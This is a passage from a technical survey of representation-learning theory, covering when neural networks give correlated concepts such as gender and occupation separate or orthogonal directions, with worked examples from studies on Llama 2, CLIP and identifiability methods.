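| all four | 0.98 | 4 | 7.96 | 4.04 |
| all but male nurses, equally common | 0.5 | 2.67 | 6.67 | 1.33 |
| only male engineers and female nurses | 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 |

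With all four combinations present, separate neurons use less energy than either mixed neuron, though the advantage over G − O becomes very small at high correlations. If male nurses are missing, G − O uses less energy than separate neurons, even though the correlation is only 0.5.

The proof moves only a small part of the coding from the separate neurons to a mixed one, because both concepts could not be recovered from a single mixed neuron. If the mixed neuron needs less activity to do the same coding, this lowers the total activity and hardly changes the penalty on the weights.

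### The inequality and the ellipse

Theorem 2.1 makes this comparison for every possible mixture. For two concepts, measure each value from its mean, and choose the sign so that the minimum is at least as close to zero as the maximum. The optimum is modular exactly when

(min w · s)² + 2w₁w₂ Cov(s₁, s₂) > w₁²(min s₁)² + w₂²(min s₂)²

for all non-zero weights w₁ and w₂. The squared minima are the squared biases of the mixed and separate neurons, and the covariance is the part of the mixed neuron's energy that depends on how the concepts vary together. The variances of the two concepts are the same on both sides and cancel. The constant λ does not appear either, so the relative cost of weights and activity doesn't affect which kind of code is best.

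In the example with all four combinations and correlation ρ, the lowest value of w · s is −(|w₁| + |w₂|), and the inequality simplifies to

2|w₁w₂| + 2ρw₁w₂ > 0.

This is true for every ρ strictly between −1 and 1, so each neuron in the best network depends on only one concept. In the limiting case, the lowest value is −|w₁ + w₂|, and the inequality simplifies to

4w₁w₂ > 0,

which fails whenever the weights have opposite signs. The best network then mixes the concepts. A direct check gives the same answer. Since gender and occupation always have the same value, a neuron can compute ½G + ½O instead of G. Its activity stays the same and its squared input weights fall from 1 to ½.

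Theorem 2.2 expresses the same condition as a picture. For two concepts, let F be the matrix with (min s₁)² and (min s₂)² on its diagonal and −Cov(s₁, s₂) off it. The optimum is modular exactly when the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every data point, encloses the curve yᵀF⁻¹y = 1. This curve is usually an ellipse. In the example with all four combinations, the convex hull is a square and the ellipse is

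y₁² + 2ρy₁y₂ + y₂² = 1 − ρ².

The ellipse touches all four sides of the square from inside. Its long axis points towards the rare combinations, female engineers and male nurses, whose corners are √2, or about 1.41, from the centre. The half-length of this axis is √(1 + ρ), which is 1.34 at a correlation of 0.8 and 1.407 at 0.98. Towards the common combinations, the ellipse extends 0.45 and 0.14 at the same correlations. The result therefore depends more on the two rare corners as the correlation gets stronger.

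By Corollary 2.3, the optimum is modular if the data include every combination of the concepts' extreme values. This condition isn't necessary for concepts with many values. For example, if two concepts vary uniformly and independently between −1 and 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1, and part of a corner can be missing without the circle extending beyond the data.

The formula in the corollary requires these combinations only for each pair of concepts, which is too weak when there are three or more concepts. Suppose a third concept T, the tense of the text, is also −1 or 1, and only the four combinations with G × O × T = 1 occur, equally often. All correlations are zero, and every pair of concepts takes all four combinations of values. But with weights of 1 on all three concepts, the lowest value of the sum is −1, so the inequality fails because it would require 1 > 3. Four neurons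 that each respond to one combination use less energy than three that each represent one concept, 4 units against 6, with the same penalty on the weights. The corollary therefore needs every joint combination of extreme values to occur, and the pairwise penalty of Roth and colleagues would not detect the missing combinations either.

### Cutting corners and adding correlation

Dorrell and colleagues confirmed the theory for linear networks. When they removed a single point from one dataset, its convex hull no longer enclosed the ellipse, and the neurons of the best network changed from modular to mixed. Across many generated datasets, the theorem correctly predicted which ones gave modular codes, while a measure of statistical dependence did not.

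They then tested nonlinear networks on three tasks:

- In the what-where task, the input is an image with a single lit pixel. The network reports which of nine regions contains the pixel ("where") and which of nine positions it has within the region ("what").
- In the autoencoding task, a network with ReLU units encodes three numbers between 0 and 1 in a code with six entries and then reconstructs them.
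- In the image task, an autoencoder reconstructs 12,288 images that vary in six concepts. Its code entries can take only ten values each, and training penalizes large weights heavily.

In each task, the team increased the dependence between concepts in different ways. They cut a corner from the data, removed points elsewhere, or added a correlation that left the range of combinations complete. To compare the effects, they needed a measure of modularity that correlation doesn't distort. A neuron that responds only to gender also gives information about occupation if the two are correlated. The team therefore measured how much information neuron j gives about concept i when all other concepts are already known, as a fraction Cᵢⱼ of what remains to be known about concept i. They then computed

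average over neurons of [max Cᵢⱼ / Σ Cᵢⱼ],

where the maximum and the sum run over the concepts, and rescaled the result so that 1 means that every neuron responds to only one concept.

In all three tasks, removing corner points reduced modularity much more than the other changes did at the same level of statistical dependence. On the what-where task, removing one corner point was not enough to make neurons in the nonlinear networks mix the two concepts, but removing more was. The linear theory also predicts some tolerance, because with nine values per concept the neighbours of a missing corner still enclose the ellipse. When the network had no penalties and its activities could be negative, the neurons mixed "what" and "where" even if the two were independent.

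A simulated navigation task separated the effects of support and correlation more clearly. Dorrell and colleagues trained linear recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, to report their position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in the others it was in one of two fixed places. Raising the share of rooms with fixed rewards strengthened the dependence between position and reward, but the neurons stayed modular until every room had fixed rewards.

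The team also showed that correlated data can make modular neurons look mixed. A recurrent network tracked three objects with correlated positions, and each neuron encoded one object. A researcher who knew about only two of the objects would find that the neurons for the third seemed to respond to both known objects.

### Mixed neurons can have separate directions

The theorem of Dorrell and colleagues is about individual neurons, so two concepts can have separate directions even when its inequality fails. The network must reconstruct both concepts with a linear decoder. Unless all the combinations in the data lie on one line, this requires the two columns of W_in, which are the concept directions, to be linearly independent. The directions merge only in the limiting case where the combinations do lie on one line. If male nurses are missing but the other three combinations are present, the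 best network has mixed neurons but separable directions.

Having one neuron per concept also depends on activities being nonnegative, because this constraint distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions. A language model's embeddings can have negative entries, so the theorem gives little reason to expect each entry to represent one concept, even when every combination occurs.

Very rare combinations have so much influence because the theory assumes perfect reconstruction. In an appendix, Dorrell and colleagues relax this assumption for a dataset of four corners, one with a probability of 1% and the others equally common. With a high penalty on reconstruction error, the network reproduced all four points and was modular. With a lower penalty, it reproduced the rare point inaccurately and mixed the concepts. At a correlation of 0.98, the difference between gender and occupation accounts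 for only 1% of the variance, so even a small reduction in energy could outweigh the error from ignoring it.

A finite dataset may also lack combinations that the full distribution contains. At a correlation of 0.98, male nurses are 0.5% of the population, and a random sample of 100 people has a 61% chance of including none. In a sample of 1,000, the chance is below 1%, but the network would still learn the difference between the concepts slowly. The theorem describes only the best network for a given set of examples, so it does not give the number of male nurses gradient descent needs to find that network.

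## When separate directions are also orthogonal

A softmax model can make the same predictions whether its separate directions for gender and occupation are 37, 90, or 143 degrees apart. Two lines of theory nevertheless link separate concepts to orthogonal directions. One changes how angles are measured, and the other derives orthogonality from the requirement that classifiers work on combinations of concepts absent from their training data.

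### Why softmax training leaves the angle open

The invented example below has one token for each combination of gender and occupation, and two models that make the same predictions. For one context, the first model's embedding is (2, 1) and the second's is (2, −1).

| Token for | Unembedding, first model | Unembedding, second model | Logit in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| male engineer | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
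| female engineer | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| male nurse | (0, 1) | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 |
| female nurse | (1, 1) | (1.8, 0.6) | 3 |

The gender and occupation directions are at right angles in the first model and 37 degrees apart in the second. The embedding vector that raises only the gender logits and the one that raises only the occupation logits are also at right angles in the first model, but they are 143 degrees apart in the second.

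Any other angle is also possible, because an invertible linear map of the unembeddings can change the angle while a matching change to the embeddings keeps the model's outputs the same. Gradient descent may still tend toward one angle, as it did in the simulations of Jiang and colleagues, but that angle depends on the algorithm and the starting weights as well as the data.

### Orthogonal by definition

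Park and colleagues respond to this freedom by changing the inner product. Instead of a · b, they use

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb,

where M is a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues. This is the same as first multiplying all vectors by the square root of M and then measuring angles in the usual way. They call the inner product causal if it is zero for the unembedding directions of every pair of causally separable concepts. In the second model of the example, the causal inner product undoes the map that tilted the occupation direction.

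For two concepts with separable directions, such an M always exists, so their orthogonality is a matter of definition. The definition becomes restrictive only with many concepts, because a space of d dimensions can have at most d mutually orthogonal directions under any inner product. If a model has distinct directions for more than d concepts, all causally separable from one another, no causal inner product exists. Interpretability researchers who assume superposition expect language models to meet this condition.

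When a causal inner product exists, it connects the model's representations of output words to its representations of contexts. Suppose ⟨u, v⟩ = 0 for the gender direction u and the occupation direction v. The ordinary inner product of Mu and v is then zero, which is the condition for changing gender in the output without changing occupation. Theorem 3.2 of Park and colleagues states this for every concept, provided there are enough causally separable concepts to span the space. The result is useful because pairs of words that differ in one concept are much easier to find than pairs of contexts that do.

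### Estimating the inner product from the vocabulary

Computing M directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts, so Park and colleagues estimate it from the unembeddings alone. To do this, they consider a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, so that rare words count as much as common ones. They assume that the amount of one concept in this word is independent of the amount of any causally separable concept, although their proof only requires the two amounts to be uncorrelated.

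Let the columns of a matrix U be the directions of d mutually causally separable concepts, each scaled to length 1 under the causal inner product.

1. The columns are orthogonal and have length 1, so UᵀMU is the identity matrix and M = (UUᵀ)⁻¹.
2. Write each unembedding as Ua, where a lists the amounts of the concepts in that word. Then Cov(g) = U Cov(a) Uᵀ, and by assumption Cov(a) is diagonal.
3. If every concept has variance 1, then Cov(g) = UUᵀ, and therefore M = Cov(g)⁻¹.

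Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing the variances in step 3 and set them all to 1. Different values would change the lengths of the concept directions but leave them orthogonal.

Measuring angles with the inverse covariance is equivalent to whitening the unembeddings (stretching and rotating them until they vary equally in all directions). The advantage is that distorting the unembeddings with a matrix A no longer changes the angles, because their covariance changes to match and keeps the inner product between any two concept directions the same.

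### When concepts are correlated across the vocabulary

The estimate relies on the concepts being uncorrelated across the vocabulary. What happens otherwise follows from a short calculation, which is not in the paper. Suppose that the unembeddings are exactly

g = G u + O v

in two dimensions, with u and v linearly independent, and that G and O have correlation r across the vocabulary. Let B be the matrix with columns u and v, and let S be the covariance matrix of G and O. Then Cov(g) = BSBᵀ. Because B⁻¹ turns u into (1, 0) and v into (0, 1), the inner products of u and v under Cov(g)⁻¹ are the entries of S⁻¹. If G and O have variance 1,

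S⁻¹ = 1/(1 − r²) × [[1, −r], [−r, 1]],

and the cosine of the angle between u and v is −r. Other variances change the lengths but not the cosine.

| Male engineers, female engineers, male nurses, female nurses (share of words) | r | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 30%, 20%, 20%, 30% | 0.2 | −0.2 | 102° |
| one third, one third, none, one third | 0.5 | −0.5 | 120° |
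| 45%, 5%, 5%, 45% | 0.8 | −0.8 | 143° |

Gender and occupation are causally separable in every row, since each could change without the other. Causal separability therefore does not guarantee that two concepts are orthogonal under the estimated inner product.

A positive correlation makes the angle larger than 90 degrees because whitening shrinks the directions in which words vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little. When most words for women are also words for nurses, the words vary mainly along u + v, so whitening shrinks u + v and stretches u − v, which widens the angle between u and v.

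The result does not depend on the original angle between u and v. For two concepts that fill the space, the measured cosine depends only on how many words of each kind the vocabulary contains. With d concepts in d dimensions, r becomes the partial correlation between gender and occupation, which is the correlation that remains after accounting linearly for all the other concepts.

The value of r does not depend directly on the correlation in the training text either. If the vocabulary has one token for each combination of gender and occupation, r is zero even when female nurses are nine times as common in the text as male nurses. A strong correlation in the text could still affect the measurement indirectly, by making the unembeddings depart from the additive form G u + O v.

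Park and colleagues report that their estimate satisfies the assumption of zero correlation. This is not separate evidence for orthogonality. When M is the inverse covariance, the covariance between the estimated amounts of two concepts is

uᵀM Cov(g) Mv = uᵀMv,

which is the inner product of their directions. Checking one quantity is therefore the same as checking the other.

### The test on Llama 2

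Park and colleagues tested their theory in 2023 on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and representations with 4,096 dimensions. They used 27 concepts, of which 22 came from a standard collection of word analogies, four were pairs of languages, and one was the difference between common and uncommon synonyms. Each concept had between 4 and 63 word pairs, and every word was a single token in Llama 2. They estimated each concept's direction by averaging the difference between the two words' vectors over all its pairs.

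To test whether each concept had one direction, the team left out a pair of words, estimated the direction from the other pairs, and projected the difference between the two left-out words onto it. For 26 of the 27 concepts, these projections were clearly larger than those of 100,000 random word pairs. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal under the estimated inner product. The exceptions formed blocks of related concepts, such as ten for verb forms and four for languages. Capitalization also overlapped with every language pair except French and Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, whereas German capitalizes all nouns.

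The team then added concept vectors to the embeddings of contexts such as "Long live the". Adding the gender vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but barely changed the odds of "King" against "king". With a large enough vector, "queen" became the most likely next word. The result for "King" is not independent of the earlier result, because the change in its odds equals the strength of the intervention times the inner product between the gender direction and the difference between "King" and "king". But the rise of "queen" shows that the estimated vector has the intended effect on gender.

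### How much orthogonality whitening produces by itself

Whitening can make even meaningless concepts orthogonal. In the extreme case, the vocabulary has one more token than the model has dimensions. If the unembeddings span the space, whitening makes all tokens equally distant from one another. The difference between two tokens is then exactly orthogonal to the difference between any two other tokens, so concepts defined by pairing tokens at random would be orthogonal too.

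Whitening makes different concepts orthogonal, but it can also prevent a real concept from having a single direction. In the invented language with one token per combination, correct prediction at a training correlation of 0.8 required three dimensions for the four tokens, because of the interaction term. Whitening then makes the gender difference for engineers orthogonal to the gender difference for nurses.

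Llama 2 has about eight times as many tokens as dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its differences exactly orthogonal. But whitening makes typical inner products small whatever the model has learned. For any vocabulary whose unembeddings span d dimensions, after centring and whitening, the root-mean-square inner product of two tokens drawn at random with replacement is exactly 1/√d of the average squared length. With 4,096 dimensions, this ratio is 1/64, or about 0.016, which is about the typical size of the cosine between random vectors in that many dimensions.

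After the paper appeared at a 2024 conference, critics tested this objection on the language model Gemma-2B. They ran the code from a later extension of the method to hierarchies, such as mammals within animals, and compared the results with those for five made-up categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each. The made-up categories showed the same right angles as the real hierarchies. The directions for joy and sadness were also at right angles, though one might expect them to be opposite. Even an unembedding matrix of random numbers gave right angles for the animal categories.

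This is a serious objection to treating near-zero inner products as evidence about what a model has learned. They would be evidence only if inner products were smaller between causally separable concepts than between arbitrary groups of words.

Whitening tends to make differences between words orthogonal, but it cannot explain why Park and colleagues found that the differences for the same concept still pointed the same way, or why related concepts formed blocks. In a test on Wikipedia passages, the direction from French to Spanish words distinguished French from Spanish contexts, while the gender direction did not. That test used ordinary inner products between embeddings and unembeddings, so it did not depend on whitening. The Llama 2 results are therefore much stronger evidence that most of the 27 concepts have single directions than that the directions of different concepts are orthogonal.

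### Three requirements for unseen combinations

Uselis and colleagues derive orthogonal directions without changing the inner product. They ask what representations must look like for a classifier trained on some combinations of concepts to work on all of them. They study an image encoder followed by a linear readout for each concept. In CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, the readout can be the vector of a text such as "a photo of a cat".

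The encoder stays fixed, and gradient descent trains the readouts on a set of combinations. Uselis and colleagues specify which training sets are valid and state three requirements:

- Divisibility: for every combination of values, some region of the space must lead the readouts to report that combination.
- Transferability: readouts trained on any valid set must classify every combination correctly, including those outside the set.
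- Stability: readouts trained on different valid sets must give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, but Uselis and colleagues list divisibility separately because it sets a minimum size for the representation. Linear readouts can recover every combination of k concepts only if the representation has at least k dimensions, however many values each concept has. A network that stores more concepts than it has dimensions can therefore satisfy these requirements for some of its concepts, but not for all of them together.

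Proposition 1 covers k binary concepts and two kinds of training set. One kind consists of any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations of concept values, one more than half of all possible combinations. The other consists of a starting combination and the k combinations that differ from it in exactly one concept.

| Binary concepts | All combinations | One more than half | Starting combination and single changes |
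|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 513 | 11 |

Both kinds guarantee a counterfactual pair for each concept. For example, the combinations form 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs whose members differ only in gender. A set with no complete pair has at most one member of each, so any set of more than 2ᵏ⁻¹ combinations contains a complete pair.

With gender and occupation, the two kinds of set are the same. Any three of the four combinations can serve as a training set, and the readouts must also work on the fourth. These sets therefore do not have independent support. The theorem does not depend on how often each combination occurs, so it allows any correlation between gender and occupation that the three combinations can produce.

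### From maximum margins to right angles

According to Proposition 1, if the three requirements hold for either kind of training set, the representation is a sum of one vector per concept, and the directions of different concepts are orthogonal. Like Jiang and colleagues' work, the proof relies on the fact that a linear classifier trained by gradient descent on separable examples approaches the maximum-margin solution. When that solution is scaled in the standard way, the examples closest to the boundary have scores of −1 and 1.

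For gender and occupation, the argument goes as follows:

1. If male nurses are missing, the male engineer is the only man in the training set. He must be the closest man to the boundary, so his gender score is −1. If male engineers are missing, the same is true of the male nurse. Stability makes the readout the same in both cases, so both men always score −1. By the same reasoning both women score 1, engineers have an occupation score of −1, and nurses have one of 1.
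2. The gender weights w point along the shortest line from the men to the women, and this line is the vector 2w/‖w‖². Without male nurses, it starts at the male engineer and ends at the female engineer, at the female nurse or somewhere between them. The occupation score can only rise or stay the same along it. Without female nurses, the line starts at one of the men or between them and ends at the female engineer, so the occupation score can only fall or stay the same. Stability makes the two lines the same vector, so the occupation score must stay the same, and the line runs from the male engineer to the female engineer.
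3. Exchanging engineers and nurses gives the same vector from the male nurse to the female nurse. Gender therefore has a single direction, and so does occupation.
4. The direction of gender is parallel to the gender weights. Changing the occupation doesn't change the gender score, so the direction of occupation is orthogonal to those weights, and therefore to the direction of gender.

Conversely, if a representation is additive and its directions are orthogonal, readouts trained on either kind of set satisfy all three requirements.

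Stability is a strong requirement, which Uselis and colleagues call an idealization and suggest relaxing in future work. Stability also requires a fixed scale for the weights, which the proof takes from the maximum-margin solution. Gradient descent on separable examples keeps increasing the size of the weights, so the probabilities that two readouts produce in practice depend partly on when each one stops training.

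### What goes wrong when the angle is not 90 degrees

The representation G(1, 0) + O(1, 1) from an earlier example has directions that are separable but not orthogonal. The table shows what happens to the gender readout when one combination is missing from its training set. The calculations are not from the paper.

| Missing combination | Direction of the gender weights | Gender reported for the missing combination |
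|---|---|---|
| male engineer | (1, −1) | man |
| female engineer | (1, 0) | man (wrong) |
| male nurse | (1, 0) | woman (wrong) |
| female nurse | (1, −1) | woman |

A readout with the weights (1, −1) would classify everyone correctly. But the training set contains female nurses and no male ones, so the maximum-margin readout uses only the first entry of the vector. Being a nurse also raises that entry, so the readout classifies male nurses as women. This stereotyped error results from this gap in the training data combined with the angle between the directions.

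Readouts can classify correctly even when the two directions are not orthogonal. If the directions have the same length, readouts trained on any three combinations classify the fourth correctly whenever the angle is between 60 and 120 degrees. But the readouts' weights change with the training set unless the angle is exactly 90 degrees. Exact orthogonality therefore follows from stability, the requirement that probabilities be identical across training sets. Without stability, even an additive representation is not guaranteed. Uselis and colleagues give two-dimensional examples where linear readouts classify every combination correctly although the vectors are not sums of one part per concept.

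This also explains how the theorem can determine an angle that softmax training does not. An invertible linear map can make the directions in this example orthogonal without changing any predictions, provided the readout changes to match. But retraining the readout gives different results in the two versions, because gradient descent maximizes the margin measured in each representation's own coordinates. Two encoders can therefore contain the same information and support the same classifications, yet a newly trained readout may classify an unseen combination correctly with only one of them.

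### Results for CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues examined three families of trained image encoders: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images and captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. The main tests used image collections in which concepts such as shape, size, colour and position vary systematically. The team estimated the vector for each value of a concept by averaging the representations of all images with that value. When every combination is equally common, these averages don't mix concepts, unlike averages over a correlated dataset.

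The team first measured how well a sum of one vector per concept reproduces each image's representation. Before scoring, they kept only the dimensions that linear readouts use and whitened them so that a few strong directions could not dominate. A score of 1 would mean a perfectly additive representation. The trained models scored between 0.4 and 0.6, and the random baseline between 0.12 and 0.42. These ranges overlap slightly, but every model scored above the baseline on each collection of images.

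These scores are moderate. In an example from the same paper, an artificial two-dimensional representation with no information about one of its two concepts scored 0.99 before whitening and 0.56 afterwards. A score near 0.5 therefore does not show that each concept has its own direction.

The comparison of directions is clearer:

| | Trained encoders | Encoder with random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between directions of the same concept | 0.53 to 0.55 | – |
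| Average similarity between directions of different concepts | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |

In the trained encoders, directions were far more similar within a concept than across concepts. This was also true of the random encoder, but its directions for different concepts overlapped about three times as much as in the trained ones. High dimension alone therefore does not explain the trained encoders' result, so the kind of objection based on nonsense categories in language models does not hold for these encoders. A similarity of 0.54 within concepts is still far from the single direction that the theorem requires.

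To connect geometry with generalization, the team trained linear readouts on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. On all three main collections, encoders with more additive representations classified the unseen combinations more accurately, and this held across a wide range of training-set sizes. This is a correlation between models, so better training could have improved both additivity and accuracy without one causing the other.

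None of these tests compares concepts that were strongly correlated in the encoders' training data with concepts that were not. The test images vary systematically, and the concepts were not chosen for how they appear together in web photographs. The results show that trained encoders have some of the predicted geometry, but not whether correlation in the training data weakens it.

### The fixed encoder

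The largest gap between Proposition 1 and the question of merged concepts is that the proposition applies only to retraining the readouts. It assumes the encoder has already assigned a vector to every combination, and only the examples available to the readouts change. In practice, the encoder itself is trained on correlated data, usually once and on a single dataset. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

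If an encoder's training images include no male nurses, its training loss does not directly constrain their representations. Suppose someone later adds photographs of male nurses and finds that readouts trained on any three combinations of gender and occupation agree and classify the fourth correctly. The theorem then shows that male nurses must lie at the fourth corner of a rectangle, but it does not explain why the encoder would have put them there. The theorem would not apply to an encoder that had merged gender and occupation into G + O, because that encoder would fail the requirements.

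Short training or too few dimensions can cause the same merger when male nurses are present but rare. A new readout cannot recover a distinction the encoder has lost, even if it is trained on balanced data.

Uselis and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on artificial data with standard classification losses. Additive representations and orthogonal directions emerged, especially with many concepts. These experiments suggest that an encoder can reach the predicted geometry during its own training, but the proposition does not establish why it would, or how strong a correlation in the encoder's data would prevent it.

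## What extra information picks out the individual concepts

Training can determine a representation up to an invertible linear map without determining which direction belongs to which concept. The representation can be written as h = Az, where z lists the latent concepts and A is an unknown invertible matrix. The columns of A are the concept directions, and the rows of its inverse are the weights that recover each concept from h. For body height and foot length, one such representation has the two concepts as its entries, and another has their sum and difference. Independent component analysis assumes that the concepts are independent, so correlated concepts require other information, such as data in which one concept stays fixed, or the assumption that only a few concepts apply to any one input.

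### Holding one concept fixed

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) uses data from interventions. In the simplest kind, an experimenter sets one latent to a constant while the others vary. An autoencoder then trains on ordinary and experimental data together, with one entry of its code constrained to have the same value for all the experimental data. The researcher doesn't need to know which latent the experimenter set, or to what value. According to Theorem 2, the constrained entry equals the fixed latent, apart from a shift and a change of scale.

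The proof has two steps:

1. The function that turns latents into observations is a polynomial, and so is the decoder, with the same degree. This makes the code a linear function of the latents, plus a constant. Take a single latent z and polynomials of degree 2. The decoder's output contains both the code and its square, and both must be polynomials of degree at most 2 in z. If the code had degree 2, its square would have degree 4, so the code must have degree 1.
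2. The constrained entry is therefore a weighted sum of all the latents. If it gave any weight to a latent that varies in the experimental data, it would vary too. It can only give weight to the fixed latent.

For height and foot length, any weighted sum of s and d is

αs + βd = (α + β)c₁ + (α − β)c₂.

Among people of the same height, this is constant only if α = β, and then it is a multiple of height.

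The polynomial step requires at least as many observed variables as the polynomial has terms, which is 286 for ten latents and degree 3, although sparse polynomials need fewer. The latents must also vary continuously. But if a representation is already linear in the concepts, as at a softmax optimum with log-linear labels, only the second step is necessary, and it also works for binary concepts. For example, to find the weights for gender, it is enough to look for a weighted sum that is the same for male engineers and male nurses but different for women.

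The theorem assumes nothing about how the latents depend on one another. Correlation matters only insofar as it limits how much the other concepts vary once one is fixed. Ahuja and colleagues count selecting from ordinary data as an intervention, for instance taking all images with one background colour. If height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8, people of the same height have foot lengths with a standard deviation of 0.6, compared with 1 in the whole population. At a correlation of 0.98 it is 0.2, so measurement noise hides the variation more easily, and at 1 there is no variation and the theorem no longer applies. Actually intervening on a concept can leave more variation than selection does. If a common cause makes height and foot length correlate and neither affects the other, setting everyone's height would leave foot length as variable as before.

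When the mixing function is not a polynomial, the theory requires many interventions on the same latent, each setting it to a different value, and recovers the latent only approximately and up to an invertible function. Interventions that weaken a latent's dependence on its causes without removing it may separate only groups of latents, not individual ones. Another theorem in the same paper shows that each latent can be recovered without interventions, up to order, shift and scale, if the latents have independent support and the mixing is polynomial. This gives some theoretical backing to the support penalty of Roth and colleagues.

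All these results restrict the mixing function more than the latents. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) instead allows general mixing but assumes linear causal relations between the latents.

### Datasets selected for a concept

Holding a concept exactly constant is unrealistic for most text and images. It is easier to collect examples in which the concept is roughly at some value, such as photographs of dark red objects. Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, model this as noisy filtering. A concept is a weighted sum a · z of the latents. Selecting for a value b changes the density p(z) of the ordinary data to

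p_b(z) ∝ p(z) exp(−(a · z − b)² / 2σ²),

where σ is the noise in the selection.

Dividing by p(z) and taking logarithms gives the log-odds that an example comes from the selected dataset:

log [p_b(z) / p(z)] = −(a · z)² / 2σ² + b(a · z) / σ² + constant.

The density p(z) cancels, so the log-odds don't depend on correlations between the latents. This is an advantage over subtracting averages. Suppose that height and foot length have a correlation of 0.8, and that someone selects people with a height near 1, with σ = 1. The log-odds depend only on height. However, the selected people's average height is 0.5 above the population's, and their average foot length is 0.4 above. The difference between the averages therefore points along the height direction plus 0.8 times the foot-length direction, as the difference of class means did for gender and occupation.

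One selected dataset is not enough, however, because its log-odds depend only on how far a person's height is from 1, not on whether it is above or below 1. An invented example with two concepts and σ = 1, which omits constants, shows how more datasets help.

| Selected for | Log-odds against the ordinary data |
|---|---|
| height near 1 | −½c₁² + c₁ |
| foot length near 1 | −½c₂² + c₂ |
| height near −1 and foot length near 0 | −½c₁² − ½c₂² − c₁ |

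Adding the first two rows and subtracting the third cancels the squares and leaves 2c₁ + c₂, which settles the sides.

Theorem 1 of Rajendran and colleagues generalizes this to n concepts. Any two models that fit all the datasets then agree on the value of each concept, except for order, shift and scale. Besides Gaussian selection noise and an injective, differentiable mixing function, the theorem assumes that:

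- the n concepts are linearly independent weighted sums of the latents,
- the pattern of which datasets select for which concepts has rank n, and some combination of the datasets cancels all the squares while leaving a linear term for every concept,
- for any two concepts, some dataset selects for one without the other, and some other dataset does the reverse.

Satisfying these conditions for n concepts takes at least n + 2 datasets, the ordinary one and n + 1 selected ones, and that number is typically enough if the selection values are drawn at random. An older proof technique would need 2n + 1. The researcher doesn't need to know which concepts each dataset selects for. This minimum of n + 2 doesn't depend on the total number of latents, so five concepts among 1,000 latents require about seven datasets, whereas most earlier methods for recovering causal latents would have required about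 1,000.

However, the theorem identifies only the chosen concepts, so a researcher learns the weights that read out each of the five but not the direction that changes one of them while leaving the other 995 latents unchanged.

In simulations with two to four concepts among three to eight latents, a network trained to tell the selected datasets from the ordinary one recovered the concepts well. A linear regression explained 94% to 99% of their variation, and the average correlation between each concept and its best-matching entry was 0.86 to 0.98. The simulations used random parameters, so they don't show how accuracy changes as a correlation gets stronger. The theorem also assumes a density, which excludes purely binary concepts.

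Rajendran and colleagues applied their framework to truthfulness in LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter language model from 2023. They assumed that the model had already learned a linear representation and estimated the direction of truthfulness from pairs of true and false answers to the same questions. They argue that averaging the differences over many varied pairs cancels everything except truthfulness. Adding this average raised accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 28.8%. A variant that gives more weight to questions similar to the current one reached 29.5%, but changed the model's other predictions more. The averaging argument fails if true answers differ systematically from false ones in some other way. For example, if true answers are usually more cautious, the average also contains a direction for caution, however many pairs there are.

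Later work drops the assumption that concepts are linear. Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, compare labelled classes of observations. In their example, sharks and turtles share the concept "ocean", but sharks are predators with sleek bodies and turtles have shells. If the classes vary enough, and the learned model uses no more links between classes and concepts than necessary, the concepts that only one of two classes has can be separated from those of the other class. This result holds for almost any smooth, invertible mixing of the concepts.

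But Zheng and colleagues treat correlation more strictly than the work on selected datasets does. They require the concepts to be independent within each class. In their view, wings and feathers meet this requirement because both follow from being a bird. Height and foot length among adults would not, because taller adults still tend to have longer feet.

### Pairs in which few concepts change

Träuble and colleagues found that pairs of images differing in one unknown concept were enough to separate correlated factors. Such pairs are rare in text, so *Identifiable Steering via Sparse Autoencoding of Multi-Concept Shifts* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) allows several concepts to change at once. As Mueller and colleagues describe the method, a sparse shift autoencoder takes the difference between the representations of two texts, encodes it linearly and reconstructs it. Training is meant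 to limit the average number of nonzero entries in the code, but in practice it limits the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to optimize. Mueller and colleagues cite the 2025 paper for the claim that these sparse codes are provably identifiable, unlike those of ordinary sparse autoencoders.

A calculation that is not from either paper suggests why the limit on nonzero entries helps and when correlation could make it fail. If only gender changes between two texts, one entry of the code (G, O) changes, but both entries of the code (G + O, G − O) change. If gender and occupation both change, both entries of (G, O) change, but only one entry of the mixed code does. On average, (G, O) therefore has fewer changed entries if single changes are more common than joint changes, and the mixed code has fewer if joint changes are more common. The table gives the average number of changed entries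 for pairs of texts that differ in gender, occupation or both, using the invented probabilities for the two concepts.

| How the pairs arise | (G, O) | (G + O, G − O) |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one concept changes | 1 | 2 |
| two people drawn at random, correlation 0 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| two people drawn at random, correlation 0.8 | 1.69 | 1.31 |

Correlation between concepts does no harm as long as the concepts often change separately within pairs. If the pairs are drawn at random from correlated data, the changes are correlated too. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.58, the mixed code becomes the sparser one, so sparsity favours the wrong directions.

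### Non-negative neurons

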